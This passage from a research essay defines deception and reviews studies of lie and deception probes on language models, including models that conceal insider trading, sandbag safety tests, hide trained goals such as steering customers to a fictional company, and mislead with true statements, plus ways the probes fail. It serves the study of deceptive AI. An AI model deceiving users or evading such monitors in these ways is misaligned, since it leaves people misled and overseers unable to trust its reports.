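The dictionary defines deceiving as causing someone to believe what is false. Mahon points out that a white object that looks red in a certain light would then deceive people who believe it is red. Steffi would also deceive Paul if she told him about a talk on Lewis, meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and he expected one on C. S. Lewis. The traditional definition excludes both cases by requiring the deceiver to bring about the false belief intentionally, while knowing or believing it to be false. Later versions also count maintaining a false belief that the target would otherwise have lost. Some also require the belief to rest on evidence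 the deceiver supplied, so Andrew deceives Ben if he gets him to believe in vampires by writing a bogus book for him to read, but not if he does it by operating on Ben's brain.

The traditional definition comes close to the target-belief criterion, because an intention to cause a false belief is a second-order state. But that definition doesn't require the deceiver to represent what the target believes beforehand. Someone who hangs up a false "beach closed" sign intends to mislead whoever comes along, and may know nothing about them. He meets the current-belief condition only if he assumes that passers-by have no opinion yet and wouldn't have hung the sign if he thought they all knew the beach was open. Most people who put up such signs probably make that assumption.

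Some philosophers think that the falsity condition is too strict. In an example Mahon discusses, Michael has no opinion on whether a bridge is safe, convinces Gertrude that it is, and the bridge turns out to be dangerous. On Thomas Carson's definition, Michael deceives her, because he need only lack the belief that the bridge is safe. Mahon does not find the objection compelling, and the target-belief criterion doesn't count Michael as a deceiver either. But his case matters for language models, which may well produce confident claims that they represent neither as true nor as false. A researcher who wants to include such claims could weaken the condition to "does not represent p as true", but this would also count a good deal of careless talk as deceptive.

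Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, define deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. They leave out the deceiver's beliefs because it is hard to say whether AI systems literally have beliefs and desires, and because the people at risk need to know whether a system regularly behaves in ways that would count as deceptive in a human. The definition also covers misleading truths, which can be identified without examining the system's internals. In one text-based game they describe, language models playing the killer made remarks such as "It's so sad to see that Billy has died." These remarks were not false, but they made players who hadn't seen the murder less likely to identify the killer.

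In *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models*, Dung (2025) begins with the minimal condition that a system can deceive if it can produce false beliefs in others to achieve its own goals. He then places each system that meets this condition on five dimensions: skillfulness, learning, deceptive inclination, explicitness and situational awareness. He argues that this account fits current usage and, more importantly, allows fine-grained comparisons between systems on dimensions that researchers can study empirically. Whether a system has explicit internal representations falls under explicitness, so Dung treats such representations as one respect in which deceivers differ, while the target-belief criterion requires them.

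The word "because" is ambiguous in definitions of this kind. Thormann (2026) reports in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes* that, in Dung's fuller wording, the behaviour occurs because the false beliefs are conducive to the system's goals. An opossum that plays dead satisfies this, since the predator's mistake helps it survive and the reflex presumably evolved for that reason. But the opossum need not represent the predator's mistake when it falls over. The selection condition is stricter, because it requires a representation of the effect to play a part in the particular choice.

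Thormann's definition, in a paper in progress, is close to the target-belief criterion. A system strategically deceives someone about p if it causes them to believe p, represents p as false, and acts out of both a desire-like state directed at their believing p and a belief-like state that the act will make them believe it. Thormann deliberately requires little for either kind of state. Even a thermostat has simple ones about temperature, but it can't deceive strategically because none of its states are about what anyone believes.

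| Account | Must a false belief result? | Must the deceiver represent p as false? | Must it represent the target's beliefs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional definition, in Mahon | Yes | Yes | Yes, as part of its intention |
| Park and colleagues | Yes, as a regular pattern | No | No |
| Dung, minimal condition | It must be able to produce one | No | No |
| Thormann | Yes | Yes | Yes, the belief that it wants to cause |
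| Target-belief criterion | No | Yes | Yes, both the present belief and the effect on it |

The philosopher Christian Tarsney, whom Thormann quotes, defends a behavioural definition because a system able to talk people into something harmful is dangerous "regardless of what's going on inside its head". Thormann agrees, but replies that a system which tracks its listeners' beliefs is more likely to succeed because it can adapt to each of them. This must be right where listeners differ a lot, but the seller's figures of 8.1 and 7.8 suggest that a crude habit can do nearly as much harm where they are mostly alike. The behavioural definitions seem good enough for deciding whether a system is safe to sell, but they don't help place a deceiver on Mitchell's scale, because a system at any of his levels could satisfy them.

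### Errors, evasions and coin flips

Thormann gives an example of an error that closely resembles deception. It is Monday, but Mary's phone shows Tuesday, and she tells John to hurry to their Tuesday seminar. He laughs at her, and because she hates it when he belittles her, she shows him the phone. He comes to believe that it is Tuesday. Mary knows what John thinks, expects the phone to change his mind, and shows it to him for that reason. She meets every condition for deception except the falsity condition. She would count as a deceiver under Dung's minimal condition because John's false belief serves her goal of not being mocked, though Thormann notes that Dung gives beliefs more weight in systems that have them.

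Thormann's parallel case is a language model trained on forum threads that falsely claim there is a seahorse emoji. If the model represents the claim as true and backs it up with a link to one of the threads, it misleads the user in the same way Mary misled John. Telling this apart from deception requires knowing how the model represents the claim, which the user can't learn from the reply.

Samuel Bronston owned a company that made films in Europe. A lawyer questioning him under oath asked whether he had any Swiss bank accounts, and he said no. The lawyer then asked whether he had ever had one, and Bronston answered that the company had had an account in Zurich for about six months. This was true, but according to the Supreme Court's opinion on Justia, he had also had a personal account in Geneva for nearly five years (October 1959 to June 1964) and had drawn checks on it for more than $180,000.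 The Court held unanimously in 1973 that such an answer is not perjury. The lawyer is responsible for noticing the evasion and asking again. According to the summary in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Perjury Cases*, the jury has to consider whether the witness believed his answer, not whether he meant to mislead.

The target-belief criterion can count Bronston as a deceiver because p need not be the sentence he spoke. Here p is "Bronston never had a personal account in Switzerland". He presumably knew that p was false and that the lawyer didn't know this. If he mentioned the company so that the lawyer would conclude there was no personal account, he meets all four conditions. If he misheard the question as one about the company, he fails at least the selection condition, even though the transcript would be the same. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger,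 2026) uses the exchange, in which Bronston said nothing false, to argue against relying on detectors that look only for statements a model represents as false. It proposes that researchers also look for a model's representations of what its listener believes.

People sometimes make false statements that they know will deceive nobody. For example, a student tells the dean that she didn't plagiarize, knowing that the dean already has the proof. She represents her denial as false, knows what the dean believes, and doesn't expect to change it. She fails the selection condition because she isn't speaking because of any false belief her denial will cause. Philosophers disagree about whether she is lying. The traditional definition of lying requires an intention to be believed, while Roy Sorensen, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that "lying is just asserting what one does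 not believe". If a lie is a statement that its maker represents as false and makes as if it were true, then she is lying without trying to deceive.

The result changes if the speaker wants the listener to form a different belief. In one of Mahon's examples, a crime boss, Maximilian, tells his henchman Alessandro that there are no informants in the organization. Maximilian secretly thinks that Alessandro is one, so he can't expect Alessandro to believe the statement. He wants Alessandro to believe that Maximilian believes it. If p is "Maximilian suspects nobody", he meets all four conditions, and his plan is third-order in Dennett's sense. A researcher should therefore check what else a well-informed listener might conclude from a false statement before deciding that it is harmless.

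A reporter that runs on coin flips fails for a simpler reason. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a system that flips one coin to decide whether it will trade on insider information and another to decide whether it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time it trades and doesn't admit it. Anybody who counts deceptive-looking outcomes will find plenty, but the second coin lands without regard to the first, to the user or to any gain. The count can go as high as we like. If the first coin comes up "trade" 90% of the time and the second comes up "don't admit it" 90% of the time, then 81% of runs look deceptive, and the mechanism is as innocent as it was with fair coins. (Park and colleagues' definition, read carefully, leaves the reporter out as well, since the coins pursue no outcome at all.)

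To find something better than coins, Shkolnikov compares two falsehoods. A trader that has used a tip protects its gains by falsely denying it, while a trader that hasn't used one gains nothing by falsely confessing. A system that favours both falsehoods may just be inaccurate. If it favours only the profitable one, the advantage of misleading the user seems to contribute to the preference. This test is useful, but a system could pass it with the rule "deny any trade that made money", which doesn't refer to the user. The habitual car seller would also pass if he denied only cracks that exist. To test whether the system represents the user's beliefs, the researcher also has to vary what the user already knows, as Shkolnikov later does in his experiments.

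### A poker program that computes what others can infer

Poker programs raise the opposite worry, that the criterion might be too easy to meet. Park and colleagues count a bluff by the program Pluribus as deception because it made a large bet without the best cards and scared the other players into folding. ReBeL, a later program, contains something that looks very like a representation of other players' beliefs. In *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games*, Brown and colleagues (2020) built it to search through "public belief states". As *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains, such a state consists of the actions everyone has seen and a probability distribution over each player's hidden cards. The distributions follow from the players' known strategies by Bayes' rule.

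A small game shows how this works. Two players each put 1 in the pot and receive one card from a jack, a queen and a king. The higher card wins. Suppose that the program bets 1 more every time it holds the king, never with the queen, and one time in three with the jack. Someone who knows this strategy but has seen no cards gives each card a probability of 1/3 at first. After a bet, the probability that the program holds the king is

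P(king | bet) = (1/3 × 1) / (1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 1/3) = 3/4

and the remaining 1/4 goes to the jack. An opponent who holds the queen arrives at the same numbers. She can pay 1 for a chance at the 3 now in the pot, which is worth 1/4 × 3 − 3/4 × 1 = 0 on average, so she does no better by calling than by folding. If the program bet with every jack, the king's probability after a bet would be only 1/2, and calling would be worth 1/2 × 3 − 1/2 × 1 = 1. How often the program should bluff therefore depends on what a bet allows others to infer.

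Suppose the program holds the jack and bets, and let p be "the program holds the king". The program has a record of its own card, so it meets the falsity condition. It computes how a bet would shift the probabilities, and the value it gives to betting depends on that shift, so it seems to meet the effect and selection conditions too. This leaves open whether it also represents what the opponent believes.

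Strictly speaking, the program does not represent this opponent's beliefs. Its distribution describes what a perfect reasoner would infer from public information, so its numbers would stay the same if she had dozed off and missed the bet, or was convinced that computers never bluff. It is also unclear whether the bluff produces a false belief. The program holds a jack, and its bet raises her probability that it holds the king from 1/2 to 3/4, so her belief about this hand becomes less accurate. But 3/4 is the correct probability given what she knows, because over many such bets the program will hold the king three times out of four.

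A programmer could easily close the first gap by adding a record of which bets each opponent had noticed and which mistakes she tends to make, and having the program update its representation of her belief accordingly. If the program then chose its bets by their effect on that representation, it would meet the target-belief criterion. Thormann accepts this kind of result, and says a similar imagined program could deceive strategically, but only about a very limited range of things. Courtland's generality and separability conditions would make us hesitate, but we have less need to infer a state that a programmer has written down.

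If the level describes how a deceiver works, without implying that it is clever in general, it seems less absurd to put a card program at level four when Hediger's gorilla might belong at level three. Anyone claiming that a system meets the criterion should then specify which falsehoods, targets and situations the claim covers. For the improved poker program, the claim covers one kind of falsehood in one card game.

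The criterion still excludes a program that could play the same strategy in the three-card game from a table with three entries: always bet with the king, never with the queen, and one time in three with the jack. Whoever wrote the table had to work out what others would infer from a bet, but the program only looks up its card. It bets in the same pattern as a program that computes the inference in every hand, so an opponent could not tell the two apart, however many hands they played.

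## Detecting that a model represents its own statement as false

A poker program's record of its own card is easy to find because a programmer decided where to store it. It is harder to find where a language model stores the fact that a sentence it is writing is false, or whether it stores that fact at all, because nobody decides this. Researchers have worked extensively on the question, mostly by training probes. Their results bear on the falsity condition, which requires a deceiver to represent p as false. There are two kinds of probe, trained on different labels, though people tend to call both lie detectors.

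### Truth probes and deception probes

A truth probe, like the one in the Paris example, learns from statements labeled true or false. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained such probes on simple factual statements that many later studies reuse. Collin Burns and colleagues searched without labels for a direction that tracks truth, and Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported that a straight line through the activations separates true from false statements. The early probes were fragile. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) note in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that Azaria and Mitchell's probes misclassified negated versions of the statements they had learned from.

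A deception probe learns to detect whether a model was told to act honestly or deceptively. The researcher tells the model to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person making statements about the world, then writes the start of its reply, such as "The blue whale is the...". The label matches the instruction, regardless of what the sentence claims. The researcher discards the activations from the last five tokens so that the probe can't just rely on whether the sentence turned out to be true.

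The training data for a truth probe labels "the blue whale is the largest mammal" only as true, while the data for a deception probe includes the sentence twice, once labeled honest and once labeled deceptive. A truth probe tests whether the activations mark a statement as false, so it may fire on a false sentence that the model is only reading. A deception probe may fire on a true statement, because it tests whether the activations resemble those of a model that has been told to deceive.

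In an example from Natarajan and colleagues, a language model plays a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company's reputation, and an airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about the 737 MAX's software problems before the crashes. The model answers truthfully, but the standard deception probe flags the answer as deceptive. Another probe, trained with an instruction to state the opposite of the facts, correctly classifies it as honest.

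### Deception probes on staged deceit

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built the best-known deception probe, described in Apollo Research's *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). They trained it on simple facts and tested it on realistic scenarios in which Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, answers deceptively. In some scenarios the model conceals insider trading, and in others it deliberately does badly on a safety test. A reader can mostly tell from the transcript that the model has the facts it is hiding, and Apollo Research hoped later work would cover cases where this isn't obvious.

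Researchers usually score a deception probe by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen deceptive answer a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. Goldowsky-Dill's probe scored above 0.96 on insider trading and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance).

Using a probe to flag deceptive answers also requires choosing a score threshold. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set theirs so that about 1% of answers to ordinary requests would exceed it, and reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce that figure only by computing the threshold from the scores of single tokens, as the released code did, instead of whole answers, as the original paper describes. Using whole answers reduced the share of deceptive answers caught in the role-playing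 scenarios from 96% to 73.2%.

The probe also fired on honest confessions of earlier deception, but far less on ordinary answers unrelated to deception. Apollo Research therefore suspects that the probe partly detects text about deception rather than deceptive text.

To find out what a probe's success depends on, Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 deception probes on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, varying the instructions, the facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The instructions explained 70.6% of the differences in performance and the facts only 2.5%. Across ten sets of deceptive and honest answers, the standard probe had an average AUROC of 0.689 and the best single replacement 0.721. The average rose to 0.797 when the researchers wrote instructions for 16 types of deception, such as white lies, evasions and bluffs, and picked the best probe for each set after seeing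 the results. On one set, in which the model is under pressure to lie about facts it knows, the standard probe's AUROC was 0.374, which means it tended to give lies lower scores than honest answers.

For that set, the benchmark includes a separate question, asked without the pressure, to find out what the model believed. Natarajan and colleagues needed no such check for their training data, because the labels don't depend on what the model knows.

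They conclude that these probes detect an intent to deceive. This may be right, but we would see the same pattern if each probe mostly learned to recognise the role described in the instructions it was trained on. When they trained a probe on part of each of the ten sets and tested it on the rest of that set, it scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Something in the activations separates the two classes almost perfectly within those nine sets, but it seems to differ from one set to the next.

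### Showing that the model knew the truth

A false answer meets the falsity condition only if the model represents it as false, so researchers need to check how the model represents it, and some don't. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) had models argue for right and wrong answers to exam questions, and their best probes distinguished the two with over 90% accuracy. They took their labels from the answer key, so an argument for a wrong answer counted as deceptive even if the model took that answer to be right.

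Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection by Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues, is stricter and counts a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently asserts when nothing pushes it to lie. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) describes the collection as seven datasets containing 72,863 lies and honest answers that four open models produced themselves. On most of the datasets, probes trained on pairs of honest and dishonest instructions did little better than chance at the 1% threshold.

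In the hardest dataset, a model is asked questions about hazardous knowledge and says it doesn't know the answers, although it has shown that it can answer them. A second language model judging the transcript can't catch these lies, because an honest model that didn't know the answer would use the same words. The benchmark's standard probe for Llama had an AUROC of 0.12, meaning it usually rated honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Al Zami and colleagues trained a similar probe on a deeper layer and got 0.936, but at the 1% threshold it flagged none of the 139 lies.

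The score of 0.936 is only slightly above the 0.916 obtained by checking whether a reply contains a denial, without using the activations. That check works well because nearly all the lies in this dataset deny knowledge and most of the honest answers claim it. Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared only replies with identical wording, 78 lies and 112 honest denials from Llama. To find a direction in the activations that tracks whether the model knows the answer, they took 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, wrote the same denial after each, and subtracted one group's average activations from the other's.

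On the identical replies, this direction scored 0.793. The top few percent of 1,000 random directions scored 0.733 or more, presumably because the lies and the honest denials answer different questions, and many directions partly pick up that difference. The knowledge direction also did clearly better than random ones on a model from the French company Mistral (0.840 against 0.755) and barely better on Qwen, a model from Alibaba (0.602 against 0.584). It fell short on Gemma (0.585 against 0.622), where there were only 34 lies to test. This is modest evidence that some models internally represent knowing the answer while they deny it. As Al Zami and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison can't fully separate the effect of the model's knowledge from the effect of differences between the questions.

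The labels may also be wrong. Cooney and colleagues had a language model recheck a related Liars' Bench dataset, in which models under pressure choose wrong answers to hazardous questions. The checking model disagreed with the official answer in 34% of cases labeled as lies and 13% of cases labeled honest. A model can believe a mistaken official answer and then lie about it, so a wrong official answer does not always make the label wrong. Cooney and colleagues are unsure how much the errors matter.

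The main concern is with models that researchers have trained to lie. A model trained to claim that the sky is green might come to believe it, or might produce the words by reflex. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hide something and kept only the lies for which the model's written reasoning showed that it knew the truth. One model treats every user as a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. When a user asked it to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it used the feminine form of the verb. On new questions where gender matters only indirectly, the better of the two base models acted on its trained belief 78% of the time.

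Cooney and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, for which chance is 0.5. The Apollo-style probe fell from 0.85 on lies that a model had been told to tell to 0.52 on these trained lies. A new probe, which reads the activations as the model answers whether it has just lied, fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but the researchers had kept only lies that were evident from that reasoning. They point out that this is circular, because proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says already requires a method of detecting the lie.

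Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, accept any of three kinds of evidence that a model believes something:

- The text in front of the model clearly states it.
- The model asserts it once the researcher removes the pressure to say otherwise.
- The model could only have done well in training by absorbing it.

Researchers trained probes on 163,016 transcripts in which the falsehood contradicts an earlier part of the text or a well-known fact. They then tested whether the probes also worked where only the second or third kind of evidence was available.

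For the second kind, they gave each model exam questions and kept those it answered the same way ten times out of ten. They then added an answer key as a hint toward a different answer. The hint sometimes failed, so they could compare answers that followed it with answers that didn't. Next they added the question "Would you have given the same answer without the answer key?", filled in "Yes" and then "No" as the model's reply, and compared the probe's scores for the two. With the model's reasoning removed, their most elaborate probe scored almost perfectly on every Qwen model with at least 9 billion parameters.

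This test shows that the activations record whether the hint changed the answer. It is weaker evidence that the model represented its answer as false, because a model that treats the answer key as reliable may have come to represent the new answer as true. Checking how likely the model was to admit the hint's influence worked about as well as the probe on the same models.

For the third kind of evidence, Hollinsworth and colleagues used models that Cooney and colleagues had trained to lie. They asked each model about a goal it had and about goals it didn't have, so that both the lies and the honest answers were denials. They tested their probe on seven of these models and one of their own. Its AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight, but only 0.63 on a model that secretly underperforms at maths. These results are much better than the earlier ones, though again the model's own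 odds of admitting the lie did as well (a median of 0.913 against 0.908).

Hollinsworth and colleagues' own model steers paying business customers toward a fictional company, Bird Labs, when they ask about renting computer chips. It behaves normally with free users and denies the goal to both groups. The probe caught 94% of the denials to business customers but 2% of those to free users. They suggest that the model plays a different character with free users, and that this character has no goal to hide. If so, a model can represent a sentence as false in one conversation and not in another, so researchers have to establish what it represents as false in the conversation where it gives the answer.

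### True answers that mislead

All of this work concerns false statements, and Hollinsworth and colleagues explicitly exclude misleading truths. Berger, who used Bronston's testimony to argue that lie detectors miss a kind of deception, also tested this claim on three small open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B). He wrote 97 questions, each with an honest answer, a false answer, and a true but misleading answer. For example, one question is about what industry Broadcom operates in. The honest answer is semiconductors, the lie is energy, and the misleading truth is that Broadcom originally manufactured LEDs.

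In his first experiment, Berger told the models to deceive without lying and had them choose an answer. Gemma chose the true but misleading answer for 50 of the 97 questions, and for 74 when given two examples. Llama chose it for 34 without examples and 67 with them. Mistral chose it for 16 and 22, no better than chance. When he told the models to lie instead, Llama and Gemma chose the false answer for most questions, while Mistral did so only when given examples.

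His second experiment tested truth probes. He trained them on 6,217 of Azaria and Mitchell's statements, either as bare sentences or as answers in a short dialogue with a question before them. He then ran all the prewritten answers through each model and recorded how many the probe flagged as false:

| Model | Probe trained on | Lies flagged | Misleading truths flagged | Honest answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
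| Llama | bare statements | 84% | 54% | 23% |
| Llama | dialogues | 84% | 74% | 7% |
| Mistral | bare statements | 79% | 57% | 28% |
| Mistral | dialogues | 65% | 82% | 19% |
| Gemma | bare statements | 84% | 47% | 18% |
| Gemma | dialogues | 80% | 64% | 5% |

Probes trained on bare statements flagged significantly more lies than misleading truths in all three models. When the probes were trained on dialogues instead, the difference remained significant only in Gemma, and they flagged fewer honest answers. Mistral's dialogue probe flagged more misleading truths than lies, but this result deserves little weight because the probe classified only 61% of ordinary test statements correctly, compared with 91% for Llama's.

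Berger suggests that the dialogue probes may have picked up deceptiveness as well as falsity. A simpler explanation is that they may have learned to detect replies that fail to answer the question correctly, since every false statement in the training dialogues is also a wrong answer to the question before it. "Broadcom originally manufactured LEDs" also fails to answer its question correctly, so such a probe would flag it whether or not the model represents anyone as misled.

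The probes trained on bare statements flagged about half of the misleading truths, which is also odd, since those sentences are true and no question came before them. The models may not have known some of these facts. Berger took his truth labels from the dataset and his own writing, and didn't check what each model knew.

Berger doubts whether any of this was deception. The models may have picked options by reflex from cues in the prompt, without any strategy for changing a belief, or they may only have been playing the part he gave them. He is also unsure whether the states that a probe reads count as beliefs. In the second experiment, the models only processed answers that Berger had written. He replies that even a reflex shows that the model has the information it would need to mislead without lying, and that truth probes have this gap either way. The second point seems right, because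 the 97 items show that a truth probe can fail to flag a misleading answer, even if nobody in the experiment was deceived.

Even a perfect truth probe would not have flagged Bronston's remark about the company's account, because the remark was true. To test the falsity condition in such a case, a researcher has to work out what a listener would conclude and then check whether the model represents that conclusion as false.

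### Falsity without a target

Suppose the clerk who reads "all our cars are sound" off a card and the seller who tailors his answer to each buyer were both language models. Both know about the cracked engine block, so a truth probe would fire on both when they deny it, although only the seller takes the buyer into account. Similarly, Mitchell's limping dog at level three can presumably tell that its foot doesn't hurt, but detecting that knowledge, even perfectly, would not place the dog higher on the scale.

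Although deceiving someone means changing what they believe, a deception probe does not necessarily detect a representation of the listener's beliefs, because it can only learn what differs between its two classes of examples. In the standard training data, they differ in whether the model has been told to be honest or deceptive, and the sentences are addressed to nobody in particular. A model could respond to that instruction by adopting a deceitful manner without representing any listener. None of the training sets described here varies what the listener already believes while keeping the statement and its truth fixed, so a probe trained on any of them could not learn to detect a representation of that belief.

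Changing a model's activations along a direction doesn't help test for deception if the direction has nothing to do with a listener. Al Zami and colleagues took the average difference between Llama's activations when it played deceptive characters and when it played honest ones. They added this difference to the activations while the model answered questions in 27 scenarios that gave it a fact to hide. Its average disclosure rate fell from 0.48 to 0.20, and two random directions had no such effect. The direction influences what the model says, but they think it probably works through the speaking style of the deceptive characters.

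At best, these probes can show that a model meets the first condition of the target-belief criterion. The evidence is most convincing where researchers have separately established what the model knew. The probes can't distinguish level three from level four, because a deceiver at either level may represent its statement as false. To distinguish them, researchers have to look for the model's representation of what its listener believes, as Berger proposes.

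## How language models represent what others believe

Researchers have mostly looked for representations of others' beliefs while models process short stories. Many of the stories follow the false-belief task, which Krupenye's team adapted for apes. In one of them, David and Marta bring home wine for a party. David puts it in the garage and goes out for snacks. While he is gone, Marta moves it to the fridge. David comes back, and the text stops at "David thinks the wine is in the". The correct next word is "garage", or "fridge" in versions where David is present when Marta moves the wine.

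### Passing the test without tracking beliefs

Michal Kosinski reported that models in OpenAI's GPT family solved standard false-belief tasks about as often as young children. Tomer Ullman then showed in 2023 that their performance fell sharply when he changed the stories in small ways that wouldn't confuse a human reader. A model trained on many such stories may have learned that the answer is usually where the character left the object. This is the kind of behaviour rule that sceptics proposed for apes.

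A model can pass in even simpler ways. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, tested a model with 3 billion weights on what one character thinks another believes about the colour of a cup. It was right 94% of the time when the story mentioned only one colour, because it could repeat that colour. When the story also gave the cup's true colour, its score fell to 28%, well below the 50% it would have got by guessing between the two. A model can also repeat whichever colour came last, which works well on any test that usually puts the right answer last.

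Training can also produce high scores without much reasoning. *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025) trained models on theory of mind tests. When it rewarded small models for correct answers, they became accurate, but their written reasoning lost its meaning.

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, controlled for several of these shortcuts. They used 12 scenarios like David's in 16 versions each, which makes 192 passages. The versions varied whether the character was there for the move, which place the passage mentioned first and which it mentioned last. Every passage mentioned both places twice. The researchers didn't ask for an answer. They compared the probabilities that the model gave to the two places as the next word:

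log odds = ln(P(garage) / P(fridge))

If a model gives "garage" a probability of 0.3 and "fridge" 0.1, the log odds of "garage" over "fridge" are ln 3, or about 1.1. A positive number counts as correct if David was away and wrong if he was present.

Among 41 models with public weights, 14 gave log odds that depended reliably on whether the character had been present. The average accuracy was 56.4%, not far above guessing. The best models reached 74.5%, while people given the same passages reached about 82.7%. Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the number of weights.

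Both people and models also leaned more toward the old location when the last sentence read "David thinks the wine is in the" than when it read "David looks for the wine in the". Trott and colleagues suggest that the word "thinks" is itself a hint that the thought is false. A model could learn this hint from ordinary text without following the story. The effect of the wording was about as large in people as in a typical model, while the effect of the character's presence was much larger in people than in any model.

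Trott and colleagues left the best current systems out of these figures because the developers reveal too little about them. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), frontier models match people on many theory-of-mind tests, although a model that correctly says what somebody thinks doesn't always act accordingly. Researchers have to examine a model's activations to find out how it arrives at its answer.

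### A character's belief and the facts

Much of this work concerns attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. For each token, a head computes three lists of numbers from the activations: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query q with the key k of each token so far, and takes in their values in proportion to e^(q·k). Suppose that the query is (2, 0) and that two earlier tokens have the keys (2, 0) and (0, 2). The products q·k are 4 and 0, so the token with the matching key gets a share of e⁴/(e⁴ + 1), or 98%. The head copies almost nothing from the other one. (Real heads first divide the products by a constant.)

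Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, trained probes on the output of each head in Mistral-7B. Their stories came from BigToM, a set of test items that its makers generated from templates. In one, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees this in one version and misses it in the other. The researchers added a statement about the pitcher to the end of the story and gave it two labels, one for the facts and one for Noor's belief:

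| Does Noor see the swap? | Statement: the pitcher contains | True? | Does Noor believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | oat milk | No | No |
| No | almond milk | Yes | No |
| No | oat milk | No | Yes |

A probe for the facts did well on many heads, but the milk is almond in both versions, so a head that merely matched the statement against the last drink in the story would do just as well. A probe for Noor's belief was no better than guessing on most heads, but reached over 80% on a small group in the middle layers. In the last column of the table, each statement is right half the time, and the same is true whether or not Noor sees the swap. Neither the statement nor whether she saw the swap predicts the answer on its own, so these heads must carry some combination of the two.

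Zhu and colleagues then changed the activations. They picked the heads with the best probes and pushed their output in the direction that a probe associated with "the character believes this, but it is false". They tested the model on questions about what characters believe:

| Model | Correct when the character saw the change | Correct when the character missed it | Correct on both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
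| Mistral-7B, unchanged | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Mistral-7B, random direction | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Mistral-7B, belief direction | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-7B, unchanged | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-7B, random direction | 72% | 49% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-7B, belief direction | 63% | 74% | 38% |

The last column, which shows how often a model got both versions right, is the most informative, because a push toward "the character is mistaken" should help when she is mistaken and hurt when she isn't. A model that ignored what the character saw would give the same answer to both versions and so would rarely get both right. Mistral's rise from 31% to 58% therefore suggests that it already distinguished the versions internally but gave too much weight to the facts when it answered. In DeepSeek, the push seems mostly to have replaced one kind of error with the other.

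The direction also had some effect on other tasks. When Zhu and colleagues took it from the belief questions and applied it while Mistral predicted what a mistaken character would do, accuracy rose from 30% to 40%. The gain is small, but we would expect such a gain if the direction was related to belief and not just to one form of question.

### Model size, training and wording

A probe with thousands of adjustable numbers can find patterns that have nothing to do with belief. Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, therefore repeated the probing with controls on 12 models from two families, Pythia and Llama-2. When they shuffled the labels, the probes' accuracy fell to chance. The probes kept most of their accuracy when the researchers compressed the activations to a much shorter list of numbers before fitting them.

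The compression result is more informative than the shuffled-label result. Shuffled labels follow no pattern, so a probe's failure on them can't show which pattern it found in the real labels. But if a few numbers are enough for the probe to work, its answer is unlikely to depend on thousands of accidental details.

Bortoletto and colleagues found that the facts of a story can generally be read from a model's earliest layers, but a character's belief only from the middle ones. This order makes sense if the model has to infer the belief from other information in the story. Probes for the character's belief were more accurate in larger models. They were also more accurate in models further trained on instructions and answers, especially small ones.

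The representations of characters' beliefs turned out to depend on wording that ought not to matter. The researchers tried four changes to the text:

- They added ten random tokens to the statement.
- They added an irrelevant statement from another story.
- They specified that the statement was about the end of the story.
- They spelled out what the character believed at the start.

They expected the random tokens and the irrelevant statement to hurt, and the other two changes to help. But even changes that should help can disturb what the probes read, as Bortoletto et al. (2024) had reported in an earlier version of the work, *Benchmarking Mental State Representations in Language Models*. According to the survey, representations of the facts are fairly stable by comparison. So the models' representations of beliefs, like the answers Ullman studied, are sensitive to changes in the prompt,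 and a probe for a listener's belief that works on one phrasing may fail on another.

### How a model looks up a belief

A probe can find information about a belief without showing how the model arrived at that information. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, worked out most of the steps models take to track beliefs in one simple type of story. They studied three models, and the layer numbers below come from Llama-3-70B, which has 80 layers.

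Here is a story of that type. Bob and Carla work in a busy restaurant. Bob grabs an opaque bottle and fills it with beer. Then Carla grabs an opaque cup and fills it with coffee. The question is what Carla believes the cup contains. The model gets to "coffee" as follows:

1. It labels the characters, objects and drinks by their order of appearance. Bob, the bottle and beer each get a 1 in their own category, and Carla, the cup and coffee each get a 2. Prakash and colleagues call these labels ordering IDs. They are present at the words for the characters and objects in layers 20 to 34.
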